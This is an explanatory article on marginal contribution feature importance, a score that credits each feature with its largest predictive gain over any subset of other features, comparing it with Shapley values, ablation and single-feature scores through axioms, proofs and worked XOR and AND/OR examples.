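# Marginal contribution feature importance, Shapley values and submodularity

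## What it means to score a feature by its predictive value

A feature importance score measures how much one input variable, or feature, helps to predict an outcome. For example, the features might be the activity levels of several thousand genes, and the outcome might be whether a patient has a certain disease. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 methods that remove features from a model and measure the effect, and there are other kinds of score. Marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), which dates from 2020, is the largest gain in predictive power that a feature brings to any subset of the other features. The Shapley value, the best-known alternative, averages these gains instead of taking the largest.

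Suppose a scientist has gene expression data for patients with and without a disease. Lab experiments are expensive, so she wants to rank the genes and test the top ones first. A common method is to train a model to predict the disease and see which genes it relies on. Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, point out that this can give arbitrary results because gene expression data contain many correlations. If two genes have identical readings and the best prediction is twice either reading, a linear model can give them weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 and predict equally well. The first gene could therefore rank at the top or the bottom, depending on which weights training happens to produce.

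More complex models have the same problem. Models with similar performance can give conflicting explanations of the same data, which Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, call the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. This matters in biomedicine because a company may use a feature ranking to decide which drug targets to test.

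### Explaining a model and explaining data

The weights in the example describe the model well but the disease poorly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed with two cases that describing a model and describing the data can require different scores. They compared two versions of the Shapley value, one that credits only the features a model uses and one that also spreads credit to features correlated with them.

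The first case was a model of loan defaults, trained on records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, the researchers set the highest-ranked features, up to ten, to their average values one after another. Following the ranking that credited only the features the model used lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, which is what a rejected applicant would want from an explanation. In the second case, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. The ranking that spread credit did better. The simulated response was a plain sum of the 40 genes plus noise, so the experiment is evidence that the two aims can favour different rankings, but it doesn't show how often they do in biology.

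Catav and colleagues give a more everyday example. A researcher wants to know what determines workers' salaries and has data on age, education, experience, gender and last year's salary. Last year's salary already contains most of the predictive information in the other features, so a model may rely almost entirely on it. A score that explains the model should then mark last year's salary as the one important feature. But the researcher, who uses the model only as a tool, would still expect education and experience to be scored as important.

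Clinical researchers face the same situation. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that genetic data often add disappointingly little to a prediction that already uses age, gender and disease state. In their main example, relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer, tumour stage has the same role as last year's salary, because genes may affect survival through tumour stage. They warn that a small added value can lead researchers to conclude prematurely that the genes are irrelevant.

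The distinction between model and data is independent of the older distinction between local scores, which concern a single prediction, and global scores, which concern the whole population. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) combine the two distinctions into four uses in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, the preprint that introduced MCI. They use "natural" for what the 2021 version calls explaining the data.

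| | Explaining a model | Explaining the natural phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Global | An engineer checks what a model is sensitive to | A scientist ranks genes that may influence a disease |
| Local | A customer asks why a lender refused credit | A patient's scan shows where the tumour is |

MCI is a score for the scientist's case, which is global and concerns the data. The discussion from here on is about that case, which has had less attention than the others. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) also separates data from model. It lists MCI among the scores for data and notes that most scores so far have focused on models.

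### The evaluation function

To score features without reference to a particular model, one first needs a number for how well anyone could predict the outcome from a given set of features. Call the set S and the number ν(S). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define it through a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions:

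ν(S) = min over c of E[loss(c, Y)] − min over g of E[loss(g(X_S), Y)]

Here Y is the outcome, X_S is the values of the features in S, and E is the average over the population. The first term is the expected loss of the best constant prediction c, which is the best possible prediction without any features. The second is the expected loss of the best rule g that can use only the features in S. So ν(S) is how much access to S reduces the lowest achievable expected loss, and it is zero for the empty set.

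The rule g can be any function, so ν is a property of the population, not of an algorithm. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of importance "intrinsic". *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) uses "extrinsic" for importance within a fitted model.

Two losses are common. Under squared error the best constant is the average of Y, and its loss is the variance of Y. The best rule predicts the average of Y among cases with the same values of S, and its loss is the variance that remains within such groups. The difference is

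ν(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]),

the explained variance. If salaries have a variance of 100 and the variance among people with the same education averages 70, then ν of education is 30. Dividing by the total variance gives the familiar R², here 0.3.

Log loss applies when the prediction is a probability for each possible outcome, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what in fact happened. The best constant prediction is then the overall frequency of each outcome, and its expected loss is the entropy H(Y), a measure of uncertainty. The best rule uses the frequencies among cases with the same values of S. The difference is

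ν(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S),

the mutual information between the outcome and the features. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a feature that completely reveals the result of a fair coin toss has a ν of 1.

Explained variance and mutual information can give different answers about whether a feature matters at all. Explained variance reflects only changes in the mean of Y, while mutual information reflects any change in its distribution. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, repeat an example in which one feature sets the mean of Y and a second, independent feature sets only its variance. The second feature carries information about Y but adds nothing to explained variance, whatever other features are known. Someone who studies what makes incomes unstable would therefore want mutual information.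 Williamson and colleagues also allow classification accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher predicted score than a random negative one). Catav and colleagues require only that ν be zero for the empty set and never fall when features are added.

That last requirement holds automatically for the ideal ν. The rules that may use education and age include every rule that uses only education, because a rule need not use every available feature. The best rule for the larger set therefore has a loss no higher than that of the best rule for the smaller one. Estimates of ν from a finite sample do not always satisfy this requirement.

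### Retraining and averaging out

Nobody knows the best possible rule, so in practice researchers approximate it with trained models. One approach is to train a new model for every subset S, using only the features in S. The other is to train one model on all the features and then average out those not in S. Covert and colleagues take the second approach in SAGE, their Shapley-based score for models. For a person whose values on S are known, they average the model's predictions over the values the missing features might have.

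A feature's score depends heavily on where the values filled in for the unknown features come from. Suppose a salary model relies on last year's salary alone and gives education no weight. To evaluate education by itself, one can average the model's predictions over the past salaries of people with the same education. If graduates earned more last year, the average prediction rises with education, and education gets credit. But drawing values that fit the known features is difficult, and the practical version of SAGE draws them from the whole population. The average prediction is then the same for everyone, so education gets no credit.

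Covert and colleagues prove that if the values do fit the known features and the model is the best possible one, averaging out the missing features gives exactly ν(S) under both squared error and log loss. This is because averaging the best full prediction over the missing features gives the best prediction from the remaining ones. Real models fall short of the best, so the result partly reflects the model.

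Retraining the model for each subset of features avoids dependence on one model's choice among correlated features, and Catav and colleagues do this when they compare MCI with Shapley values. It takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. The smaller models can also predict badly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, simulated outcomes that depended only on products of independent features, so that no feature had any predictive value alone. They tuned each boosted-tree method once on the full set of features and reused the settings for the single-feature models. The estimated single-feature scores should all have been zero, but their absolute values added up to an average of between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, depending on the method, against about 0.07 for TabPFN-3, a pretrained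 model for tables. They suspect that the reused settings explain part of the gap.

Van de Wiel and colleagues prefer averaging out for a related reason. Their models fit linear effects for thousands of genes and more flexible effects for a few clinical variables. When refitted without a clinical variable that has a curved effect, the model may need curved effects for the genes correlated with it, which the linear part does not allow. So retraining is closer to the data in principle, provided each new model suits its own subset of features.

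### Gains, and two simple ways to pick one

With ν in hand, the marginal contribution of a feature f to a set S is the gain from adding it:

Δ(f, S) = ν(S with f) − ν(S)

The marginal contribution of f to S is never negative, because adding a feature never lowers ν. Under log loss, it is the information f carries about the outcome beyond what S already provides. A feature has a separate marginal contribution for every subset of the other features. With 20 features, that means 524,288 numbers per feature, which an importance score has to reduce to one.

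The two simplest scores each use only one of the feature's marginal contributions. The single-feature score is Δ(f, ∅) = ν({f}), the predictive power of the feature alone. Catav and colleagues call it bivariate association and note that it is widely used in genome-wide association studies, which test genetic variants for a link to a trait. The ablation score is the loss in ν when f is removed from the full set. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, uses the names leave-one-covariate-in and leave-one-covariate-out, respectively, for the procedures that estimate the two scores.

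For the salary data, the single-feature score looks like the better choice. Education predicts salary to some extent by itself, but its ablation score is close to zero as long as last year's salary stays in the set. But both scores fail on a small example that Catav and colleagues use. Let f1 and f2 be two independent fair coin tosses, and let Y = f1 XOR f2, so Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Either feature alone leaves Y at fifty-fifty, but together they determine it. In bits, ν({f1}) = ν({f2}) = 0 and ν({f1, f2}) = 1, so each feature has a single-feature score of 0 and an ablation score of 1. If we add a third feature that is an exact copy of f1, the ablation score of f1 also falls to 0, because the copy provides the same information when f1 is removed.

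| Feature | Single-feature score | Ablation score, two features | Ablation score with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of f1 | 0 | not present | 0 |

The missing bit appears when f1 is added to {f2}, where Δ(f1, {f2}) = 1 in both situations. Neither simple score measures f1's contribution to this subset, which contains f1's partner but not its copy.

Exact copies are rare in real data, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume there are none, arguing that repeated features can be filtered out beforehand. Near copies cause much the same problem. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which Y is the product of two independent standard normal features, Z and W, plus noise, and a third feature Q has correlation ρ with Z. All three single-feature scores are zero. The ablation scores are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. At a correlation of 0.9, Z scores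 only 0.19, although Z and W have identical roles in producing Y.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question. Reyero Lobo and colleagues hold that a feature should get zero importance exactly when it adds no information beyond the other features, and the ablation score is correct by that standard. It is also the natural score for someone deciding whether one more measurement is worth paying for. It is much less useful to the scientist ranking genes, because two genes that carry the same signal would both drop to the bottom of her list.

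However, a score that credits redundant features can also credit a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider two features with a correlation of 0.6, of which only the first enters the formula for the outcome. If the formula is linear and there is no noise, the second feature explains 36% of the variance on its own but adds nothing once the first is known. Education could show the same pattern next to last year's salary, even if it did raise pay. A feature with no effect and a cause that works through another feature can have the same ν on every subset, so no score computed from ν can distinguish them. Van de Wiel and colleagues supply the missing causal knowledge by assuming that genes influence the state of the disease and not the other way round.

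## The score: a feature's largest gain over any subset

MCI reduces a feature's marginal contributions to one number by taking the largest. If F is the set of all features, the score of f is

MCI(f) = max over S ⊆ F of Δ(f, S).

Here S can be any subset of the other features, including the empty set and the full set. Catav and colleagues also allow subsets that already contain f, while *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* leaves them out. The score is the same either way, because adding f to a set that already contains it gives a gain of zero, and no gain is negative.

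In the salary data, education alone explained 30 of the 100 units of variance. Its MCI is therefore at least 30, since the empty set is one of the subsets. Unlike the ablation score, the MCI stays at 30 or more when the dataset includes last year's salary.

A context for a feature is a subset at which the feature reaches its largest gain. In the XOR example with a copy of f1, both f1 and the copy have an MCI of 1, and the only context for each is {f2}. f2 also scores 1, but its contexts are f1, the copy, and the two together. Catav and colleagues suggest that contexts can give a scientist extra insight, and here the context for f1 shows that f1 is useful only in combination with f2. If the empty set is a context for a feature, the feature's MCI equals its single-feature score, and no other features make it more useful than it is alone.

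Game theorists used the same quantity decades earlier. In a cooperative game, a player's maximum marginal worth is the most that player adds to any group of other players. Kikuta and Shapley (1986) recall in *On Milnor's Classes "L" and "D"* that John Milnor proposed in 1952 to call an outcome reasonable only if no player receives more than this maximum. Such outcomes always exist, and Kikuta and Shapley note that they include most of the standard solutions of cooperative game theory. MCI gives every feature its maximum. Paying every player the maximum would usually be impossible, because the payments would add up to more than the players had earned together, but importance scores are not payments and don't have this limit.

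### The three axioms

Catav and colleagues justify the maximum by deriving it from three axioms about scoring rules. A scoring rule gives each feature f a score I(f) for any set of features and any ν. One of the axioms uses an operation called elimination, which removes some features from F and leaves ν unchanged on every subset of the rest, as if the researcher had never measured the removed features.

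1. Marginal contribution: I(f) is at least ν(F) − ν(F without f), the ablation score.
2. Elimination: eliminating other features never raises the score of f.
3. Minimalism: no rule that satisfies marginal contribution and elimination gives any feature a lower score.

The reason for marginal contribution is that if a feature improves the prediction even when all the others are available, it must be worth at least that improvement.

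Catav and colleagues defend elimination in two steps. Some features are useful only in combination with others, as in the XOR example, where removing f2 from the data can make f1 look worthless. This is why scores may fall when features are removed. They also argue that if a feature has high predictive power with the current features, measuring more features does not take that power away, so adding features should not lower any score. The ranking can still change, because a new feature may raise some scores more than others.

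The marginal contribution and elimination axioms don't determine a unique rule, since doubling all the scores of a rule that satisfies them gives another rule that also does. The third axiom, minimalism, requires the smallest scores that satisfy the other two.

### Why only one score satisfies them

Catav and colleagues prove in their preprint that MCI is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms. Most of the proof is an induction on the number of features, which shows that the marginal contribution and elimination axioms together force a score of at least the largest gain.

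If f is the only feature, it has only one gain to consider, ν({f}), and marginal contribution requires a score of at least that. Now suppose the claim holds for every set of fewer than n features, and let F have n. Take a context S* for f that does not contain f itself. There are two possibilities:

- S* contains all the other features. The largest gain is then the ablation score, and marginal contribution requires a score at least that high.
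- S* leaves out some other feature g. Eliminate g. The remaining n − 1 features still include f and all of S*, and ν has not changed on them, so by assumption f scores at least Δ(f, S*) there. By the elimination axiom, f's score in the full set is no lower.

Either way, f scores at least Δ(f, S*), which is its largest gain.

The proof doesn't need induction, because the elimination axiom lets us remove any number of features at once. If we remove every feature except f and those in S*, the ablation score of f in the smaller dataset is Δ(f, S*). By the marginal contribution axiom, the importance of f there is at least Δ(f, S*), and by the elimination axiom, its importance in the full set is at least as high. MCI is therefore also the highest ablation score f could have in any dataset consisting of f and some subset of the other features.

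The maximum itself satisfies the axioms. It satisfies marginal contribution because the set of all the other features is one of the subsets considered. It satisfies elimination because removing features leaves fewer subsets, and the maximum over fewer subsets cannot be larger. Every rule with these two properties scores each feature at least as high as the maximum does, so the maximum is the smallest such rule and satisfies minimalism. It is the only rule that does, because two smallest rules would each have to score no higher than the other, which makes them equal.

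### What each axiom contributes

The proof is short, so the case for MCI depends mostly on whether one accepts the axioms. Without the elimination axiom, the smallest rule that satisfies marginal contribution is the ablation score. If we drop the marginal contribution axiom instead, the smallest rule gives every feature a score of zero.

Without minimalism, many scoring rules satisfy the other two axioms, marginal contribution and elimination, and these rules can rank features differently. Catav and colleagues mention only multiples of a valid score, which preserve the ranking. But a rule that gives every feature the score ν(F) also satisfies both axioms, without ranking the features at all. Another rule that satisfies them adds each feature's single-feature score to its MCI. Under this rule, a feature that provides 0.8 bits alone would score 1.6 and rank above an XOR feature that provides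 1 bit but only with its partner. Minimalism selects among these rules by giving no feature more credit than the other two axioms require.

A reader who finds that arbitrary can still use half of the result: any rule that satisfies the marginal contribution and elimination axioms scores every feature at least as high as MCI does. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022) keep elimination but not minimalism, and they acknowledge that their axioms do not single out one score.

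Elimination is the most demanding axiom, because it implies that measuring a new feature can never lower an existing score. The feature in the earlier example explained 36% of the variance, but only through its correlation with another feature. If a researcher has measured only the first feature, the marginal contribution axiom requires its score to be at least 0.36. If she then measures the second, which completely determines the outcome, the first adds nothing, but elimination still requires its score to stay at 0.36 or above.

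Reyero Lobo and colleagues, by contrast, propose a minimal axiom, under which the old feature must now score zero. No score can satisfy marginal contribution, elimination and the minimal axiom together. But they accept that the right treatment of overlap depends on the purpose. When predicting house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. Someone who wants to know what each contributes uniquely should discount both for the overlap, but someone interested in how useful they are as predictors may not want to.

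Catav and colleagues' defence of elimination is sound if importance means predictive power. How well education predicts salary is a fact about the population, and it does not change when a researcher measures something else. Janssen and colleagues similarly argue that the strength of an observed relationship should not drop because somebody added features. The defence is weaker if a scientist takes the score as evidence of a cause. Measuring a common cause of two variables is a standard way to discover that neither affects the other, but the score cannot reflect this discovery because adding a feature never lowers the scores of the others.

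The commitment also makes a high score more conclusive than a low one. Leaving aside errors in estimating ν, a high MCI stays high however many features the researcher adds, but a low one may rise. If she has measured f1 but not its XOR partner f2, f1 scores 0, and its score rises to 1 once she measures f2.

### Properties that follow from the maximum

Catav and colleagues prove several further properties that follow almost immediately from the definition. Below, f_i and f_j are any two features and ω is a second evaluation function on the same features.

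| Property | Statement | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any subset scores 0 | All its gains are 0, so the largest is 0 |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features have equal scores | Every gain of one matches a gain of the other |
| Super-efficiency | ν(S) is at most the sum of the scores in S | Adding the features of S one by one gives gains that sum to ν(S), and none exceeds that feature's MCI |
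| Sub-additivity | The score under ν + ω is at most the score under ν plus the score under ω | The largest sum of two gains cannot exceed the sum of the largest gains |
| Scaling | Multiplying ν by a positive number multiplies every score by it | Every gain changes by the same factor |
| Duplication invariance | Adding a copy of a feature changes no existing score | The original can replace the copy in any context |

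The converse of the dummy property also holds. Because no gain is negative, a feature that scores 0 adds nothing to any subset.

To prove symmetry, call f_i and f_j interchangeable if ν(S with f_i) = ν(S with f_j) for every S that contains neither. Their gains on any such S are equal. If S contains f_j, replacing f_j with f_i gives a set with the same ν, and adding f_j to that set gives the same result as adding f_i to S, so these two gains are also equal. Catav and colleagues state the condition for every subset S. Read literally, that would cover only copies, since S = {f_i} would require f_j to add nothing to f_i. The weaker condition is enough for the proof and also covers the XOR pair, where neither feature is a copy of the other. The same replacement argument proves a one-sided version, which they call monotonicity: if ν(S with f_j) ≥ ν(S with f_i) for every S that contains neither,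 f_j scores at least as high as f_i.

Scaling means that changing units, such as from bits to nats (natural-logarithm units), doesn't change the features' ranking. Changing the loss, say from mutual information to explained variance, can reorder the features because it is not a rescaling.

Sub-additivity does not guarantee that a feature's importance in a population is the average of its importance for the individuals in it, which one might want. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* shows that MCI lacks this property, using an example with two individuals and two features, f0 and f1. In the example, the value of each subset for the population is the average of its values for the individuals.

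| Subset | First individual | Second individual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f0} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {f1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {f0, f1} | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the first individual, f0 adds 1 when it joins f1 and nothing alone. For the second, it adds 1 alone and nothing when it joins f1. Its largest gain is 1 for each individual. When their values are averaged, f0 adds 0.5 whether alone or with f1, so its MCI for the population is 0.5. The population score is lower because f0 makes its largest gain in a different context for each individual, but a score computed from the averages has to use one context for everybody.

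Duplication invariance means that adding a copy of a feature changes no existing score, and it is the property that most directly helps the scientist with thousands of correlated genes. By the elimination property, adding a copy cannot lower any score. It cannot raise one either, because if a context includes the copy but not the original, swapping them changes nothing, and if it includes both, the copy can be dropped. The copy gets the same score as the original by symmetry. Janssen and colleagues want this invariance for any feature computed from existing ones, not only for copies, but MCI does not always provide it. For example, if Y = f1 and f2 is an unrelated coin toss, adding the feature f1 XOR f2 raises the score of f2 from 0 to 1.

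### A worked example

Let f1, f2 and f3 be independent fair bits and let Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), an example that Catav and colleagues use to criticise Shapley values. Y is 1 in three of the eight equally likely cases, so its entropy is 0.954 bits.

The value of f1 alone is how much seeing it reduces the uncertainty about Y. If f1 is 0, Y is certainly 0. If f1 is 1, Y is 1 with probability 3/4, which leaves an entropy of 0.811 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.406 bits, so ν({f1}) = 0.954 − 0.406 ≈ 0.549, using unrounded values. The table below shows the result of the same calculation for every subset, with the gain from adding each feature.

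| Subset S | ν(S) | Gain from f1 | Gain from f2 | Gain from f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| f1 | 0.549 | – | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| f2 | 0.049 | 0.656 | – | 0.156 |
| f3 | 0.049 | 0.656 | 0.156 | – |
| f1, f2 | 0.704 | – | – | 0.250 |
| f1, f3 | 0.704 | – | 0.250 | – |
| f2, f3 | 0.204 | 0.750 | – | – |
| f1, f2, f3 | 0.954 | – | – | – |

The MCI scores are the largest entry in each of the last three columns, which is 0.75 for f1 and 0.25 each for f2 and f3. Each feature reaches its score when added to the other two. When f2 and f3 are known, Y equals f1 unless f2 and f3 are both 0, so f1 is worth a full bit in three cases out of four. f2 decides Y only when f1 is 1 and f3 is 0, which happens a quarter of the time.

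Since every context here is the full set of other features, the ablation scores are also 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. If a copy of f1 is added, f1's ablation score falls to 0, but its MCI remains 0.75.

The three scores add up to 1.25 bits, but there are only 0.954 bits to explain. Super-efficiency allows this, so the scores are not shares of a total. The scores also don't add up within a group. The scores of f2 and f3 sum to 0.5 bits, although the pair adds at most 0.406 bits to any subset, when it joins f1.

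Dividing each score by the sum to get percentages would undo the method's main benefit. In the original data, f1 would get 60%. Adding three copies of f1 would raise the sum to 3.5 and lower f1's share to 21%, although its score would still be 0.75. That score is better read on its own, as the number of bits f1 provides in its best context.

### Why the score should not select features

Catav and colleagues warn against choosing which features to keep in a model by ranking them with a score meant to explain data, because a selection method should keep only one of two identical features, while an explanation of the data should treat them as equal.

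If we add one copy of f1 to the AND/OR example and select the two features with the highest scores, we get f1 and its copy. Together they provide 0.549 bits, no more than f1 alone, while f1 and f2 would have provided 0.704. If we add three copies, the top four features still provide only 0.549 bits.

Feature selection depends on whether a feature is redundant, so *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the smallest gain instead of the largest. One of its examples is a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences Y. X1 and the independent noise added at each step all have variance 1. In units of explained variance, the gains of X1 range from 0 to 1, those of X2 from 0 to 2, and those of X3 from 1 to 3. The largest gains, which are the MCI scores, are 1, 2 and 3, so all three features count as important. The smallest are 0, 0 and 1, so only X3 is selected. Both results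 are reasonable because all three variables carry information about Y, but anyone who has X3 can predict Y just as well without the other two.

Scoring a feature by its smallest gain can also miss useful features. Zheng and Raskutti assume that a feature that adds nothing to some subset also adds nothing to any larger one. XOR violates this assumption because each feature adds nothing alone, but the two together determine the outcome. The smallest gain is 0 for both, so a selection based on it would discard them.

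Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, apply the same idea to models trained on real samples, where an extra feature can make predictions worse. They call a model acceptable if it reaches 95% of the full model's performance, and a feature harmful if adding it to some subset makes an acceptable model unacceptable. With the ideal ν, no feature could be harmful in this sense, since adding a feature never lowers ν. After a check on validation data, they removed an average of 12.5% of the features in six benchmark datasets with almost no loss of performance on held-out data. However, they found no significant difference when they tested their method against other ways of removing the same number of features.

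## How the score compares with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in which Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a jointly produced sum fairly among the people who helped to produce it. To apply it to features, imagine adding them one at a time in a random order and noting each feature's gain at the moment it joins. The Shapley value of f is its average gain over all possible orders:

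φ(f) = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of Δ(f, the features before f)

Here n is the number of features and n! is the number of orders.

Many of these orders have the same set S before f, only arranged differently. If we group them, the Shapley value becomes a weighted average over subsets:

φ(f) = the sum over all S without f of w(S) × Δ(f, S), where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

|S| is the number of features in S. The first factorial counts the arrangements of the features before f, and the second counts the arrangements of those after it. The weights add up to 1, and each size of subset gets the same total weight, 1/n. A single subset therefore counts for much more if few others have its size. With 20 features, the empty set has a weight of 1/20, while any particular set of ten has a weight of about one in 1.8 million.

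In the example Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The Shapley value of f1 is

0.549/3 + 0.656/6 + 0.656/6 + 0.750/3 ≈ 0.65 bits,

and f2 and f3 get 0.15 each. The MCI scores were 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, so both methods rank the features in the same way here.

### The four axioms side by side

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. MCI satisfies two of them and weaker versions of the other two.

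| Axiom | Shapley value | MCI |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores of all features sum to ν(F) | The scores sum to ν(F) or more (super-efficiency) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features have equal scores | The same |
| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any subset scores 0 | The same |
| Additivity | The score under ν + ω is the sum of the scores under ν and ω | It is at most that sum (sub-additivity) |

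Shapley values satisfy efficiency, so they divide the value of the full feature set among the features. In the AND/OR example they add up to the full 0.954 bits, while the MCI scores add up to 1.25. Efficiency only concerns the full set. For smaller sets, Covert and colleagues point out that Shapley values are the scores whose sums come closest to ν(S) across all subsets S, as measured by weighted least squares. The MCI scores of the features in S add up to an upper limit on ν(S), which can be quite loose. For example, f2 and f3 together are worth 0.204 bits, but their MCI scores sum to 0.50, compared with 0.30 for their Shapley values.

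Because Shapley values are additive, if the ν of a population is the average of its members' ν, a feature's Shapley value for the population is the average of its values for the members. In the earlier example with two individuals, f0 has a Shapley value of 0.5 for each person and for the population, but its MCI is 1 for each person and 0.5 for the population. Covert and colleagues use additivity to show that SAGE is an average of scores for single predictions. MCI has no such link between individual and population scores.

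Covert and colleagues also list monotonicity. If each of a feature's gains is at least as large for predicting one disease as for predicting another, its score for the first disease must be at least as high. MCI has this property too, since raising every gain cannot lower the largest one.

### What happens when a feature has copies

No score can satisfy efficiency and symmetry and also be unaffected by copies (duplication invariance). Suppose the data contain one feature, worth 1 bit. It scores 1 by efficiency. If we add a copy, symmetry makes the two scores equal and efficiency makes them sum to 1, so each feature scores 0.5. Duplication invariance would require both to score 1.

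Catav and colleagues show how large this effect can get by adding three copies of f1 to the AND/OR example. The table also includes the cases with one and two copies.

| Number of features identical to f1, including f1 | Shapley value of each | Their Shapley values combined | Shapley value of f2 and of f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
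| 4 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

With three extra copies of f1, its Shapley ranking falls from first to last, although its relation to the outcome has not changed. The MCI scores stay at 0.75 for f1 and each of its copies, and at 0.25 for f2 and f3. These figures use the ideal ν, so better models or more data would not remove the effect.

Adding copies of f1 splits its original Shapley value among them and also lowers their combined value, because f2 is more useful once f1 is known. A single f1 comes before f2 in half of all orders. With four identical features, at least one comes before f2 in four-fifths of the orders, so f2 makes its larger contribution more often. As the number of copies grows, their combined Shapley value approaches 0.549, the value of f1 alone, and that of f2 rises to about 0.20.

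The direction of this shift depends on how the features interact. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) start with two features, A and B, and add an exact copy of B. They discuss explanations of single predictions, but the calculation holds for any ν. Before the copy is added, A's Shapley value gives equal weight to the gain from adding A alone and the gain from adding A after B. Afterwards the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. So copying B raises A's Shapley value if the two features complement each other and lowers it if they overlap.

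Imperfect copies also dilute a feature's Shapley value. In another example from Catav and colleagues, X1 equals the outcome exactly and every other feature has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Measured as a share of explained variance, MCI gives X1 a score of 1 and the others 0.25 each, however many there are. The Shapley value of X1 is 0.48 with nine other features and 0.11 with 99, and it approaches zero as more are added. X1 still ranks first, but readers can no longer tell from its score that it predicts the outcome perfectly. Catav and colleagues worry about a biologist who suspects that a biochemical pathway causes a disease and so measures many molecules from it, because the more of them she measures, the lower their Shapley values tend to be.

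### Why MCI is an upper bound

Catav and colleagues note that MCI is never smaller than the Shapley value, the ablation score or the single-feature score. All three are weighted averages of a feature's gains, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. No such average can exceed the largest gain:

the sum of w(S) × Δ(f, S) ≤ the sum of w(S) × MCI(f) = MCI(f).

The single-feature score puts all the weight on the empty set, the ablation score puts it all on the set of all other features, and the Shapley value spreads it over every subset of the other features. If we chose the weights separately for each feature to make its score as high as possible, we would put all the weight on a subset to which the feature adds the most, and the result would be MCI.

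| Score | f1, no copies | f1, three extra copies | f2, no copies | f2, three extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature score | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ablation score | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| MCI | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When ν is submodular, the single-feature score always equals MCI. The Shapley value equals MCI only if the feature brings the same gain to every subset, because the average gives every subset some weight. A large difference between the Shapley value and MCI therefore means the feature's usefulness depends heavily on which other features are known.

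Since no gain is negative, the Shapley value and MCI are each zero only when every gain is zero, so the same features have zero importance under both scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticise Shapley values for giving credit to features that add nothing once the others are known. This objection applies even more strongly to MCI. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.6, the feature with no effect has a Shapley value of 0.18 and an MCI of 0.36.

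The upper bound doesn't determine how features rank, and the two scores can rank them differently even when no features are redundant. Suppose the outcome consists of two separate results, f1 XOR f2 and a biased coin toss f3 that carries 0.8 bits. f3 always adds 0.8 bits, so it scores 0.8 by both methods. f1 adds 1 bit after f2 and nothing before it, which gives it a Shapley value of 0.5 and an MCI of 1. The Shapley value ranks f3 above f1 because f1 adds information in only half of the orders, while MCI ranks f1 higher because it counts only a feature's largest contribution. The MCI ranking seems more useful to a scientist who can study f1 together with f2, but she would have to know about f2.

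### WeightedSHAP

Other scores allow some choice of weights, but less than MCI does. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou drop the efficiency axiom. They argue that it is not essential for ranking features, because multiplying every score by a constant leaves the order unchanged. Like the Shapley value, their score averages a feature's gains over all subsets of each size, but it then gives the sizes different weights. The user specifies what a good explanation should achieve, and an algorithm picks the weights that achieve it best, with the same weights for every feature.

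WeightedSHAP explains single predictions of a model. In a simulation with 100 features, all correlated at 0.6, Kwon and Zou revealed each case's features in order of importance and added up the gap between the model's expected and actual predictions at each step. The total error averaged 1.65 for the Shapley ranking and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. They also report that WeightedSHAP beat both MCI and the Shapley value on several real datasets. However, they chose the weights to minimise this error, and a ranking does worse on this test if it puts redundant features together at the top, as MCI is designed to do.

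If we apply the same kind of weighting to ν, the result can't exceed MCI, but it can be lower than the Shapley value. For instance, if all the weight is on the empty set, f2 in the AND/OR example scores 0.05 instead of 0.15.

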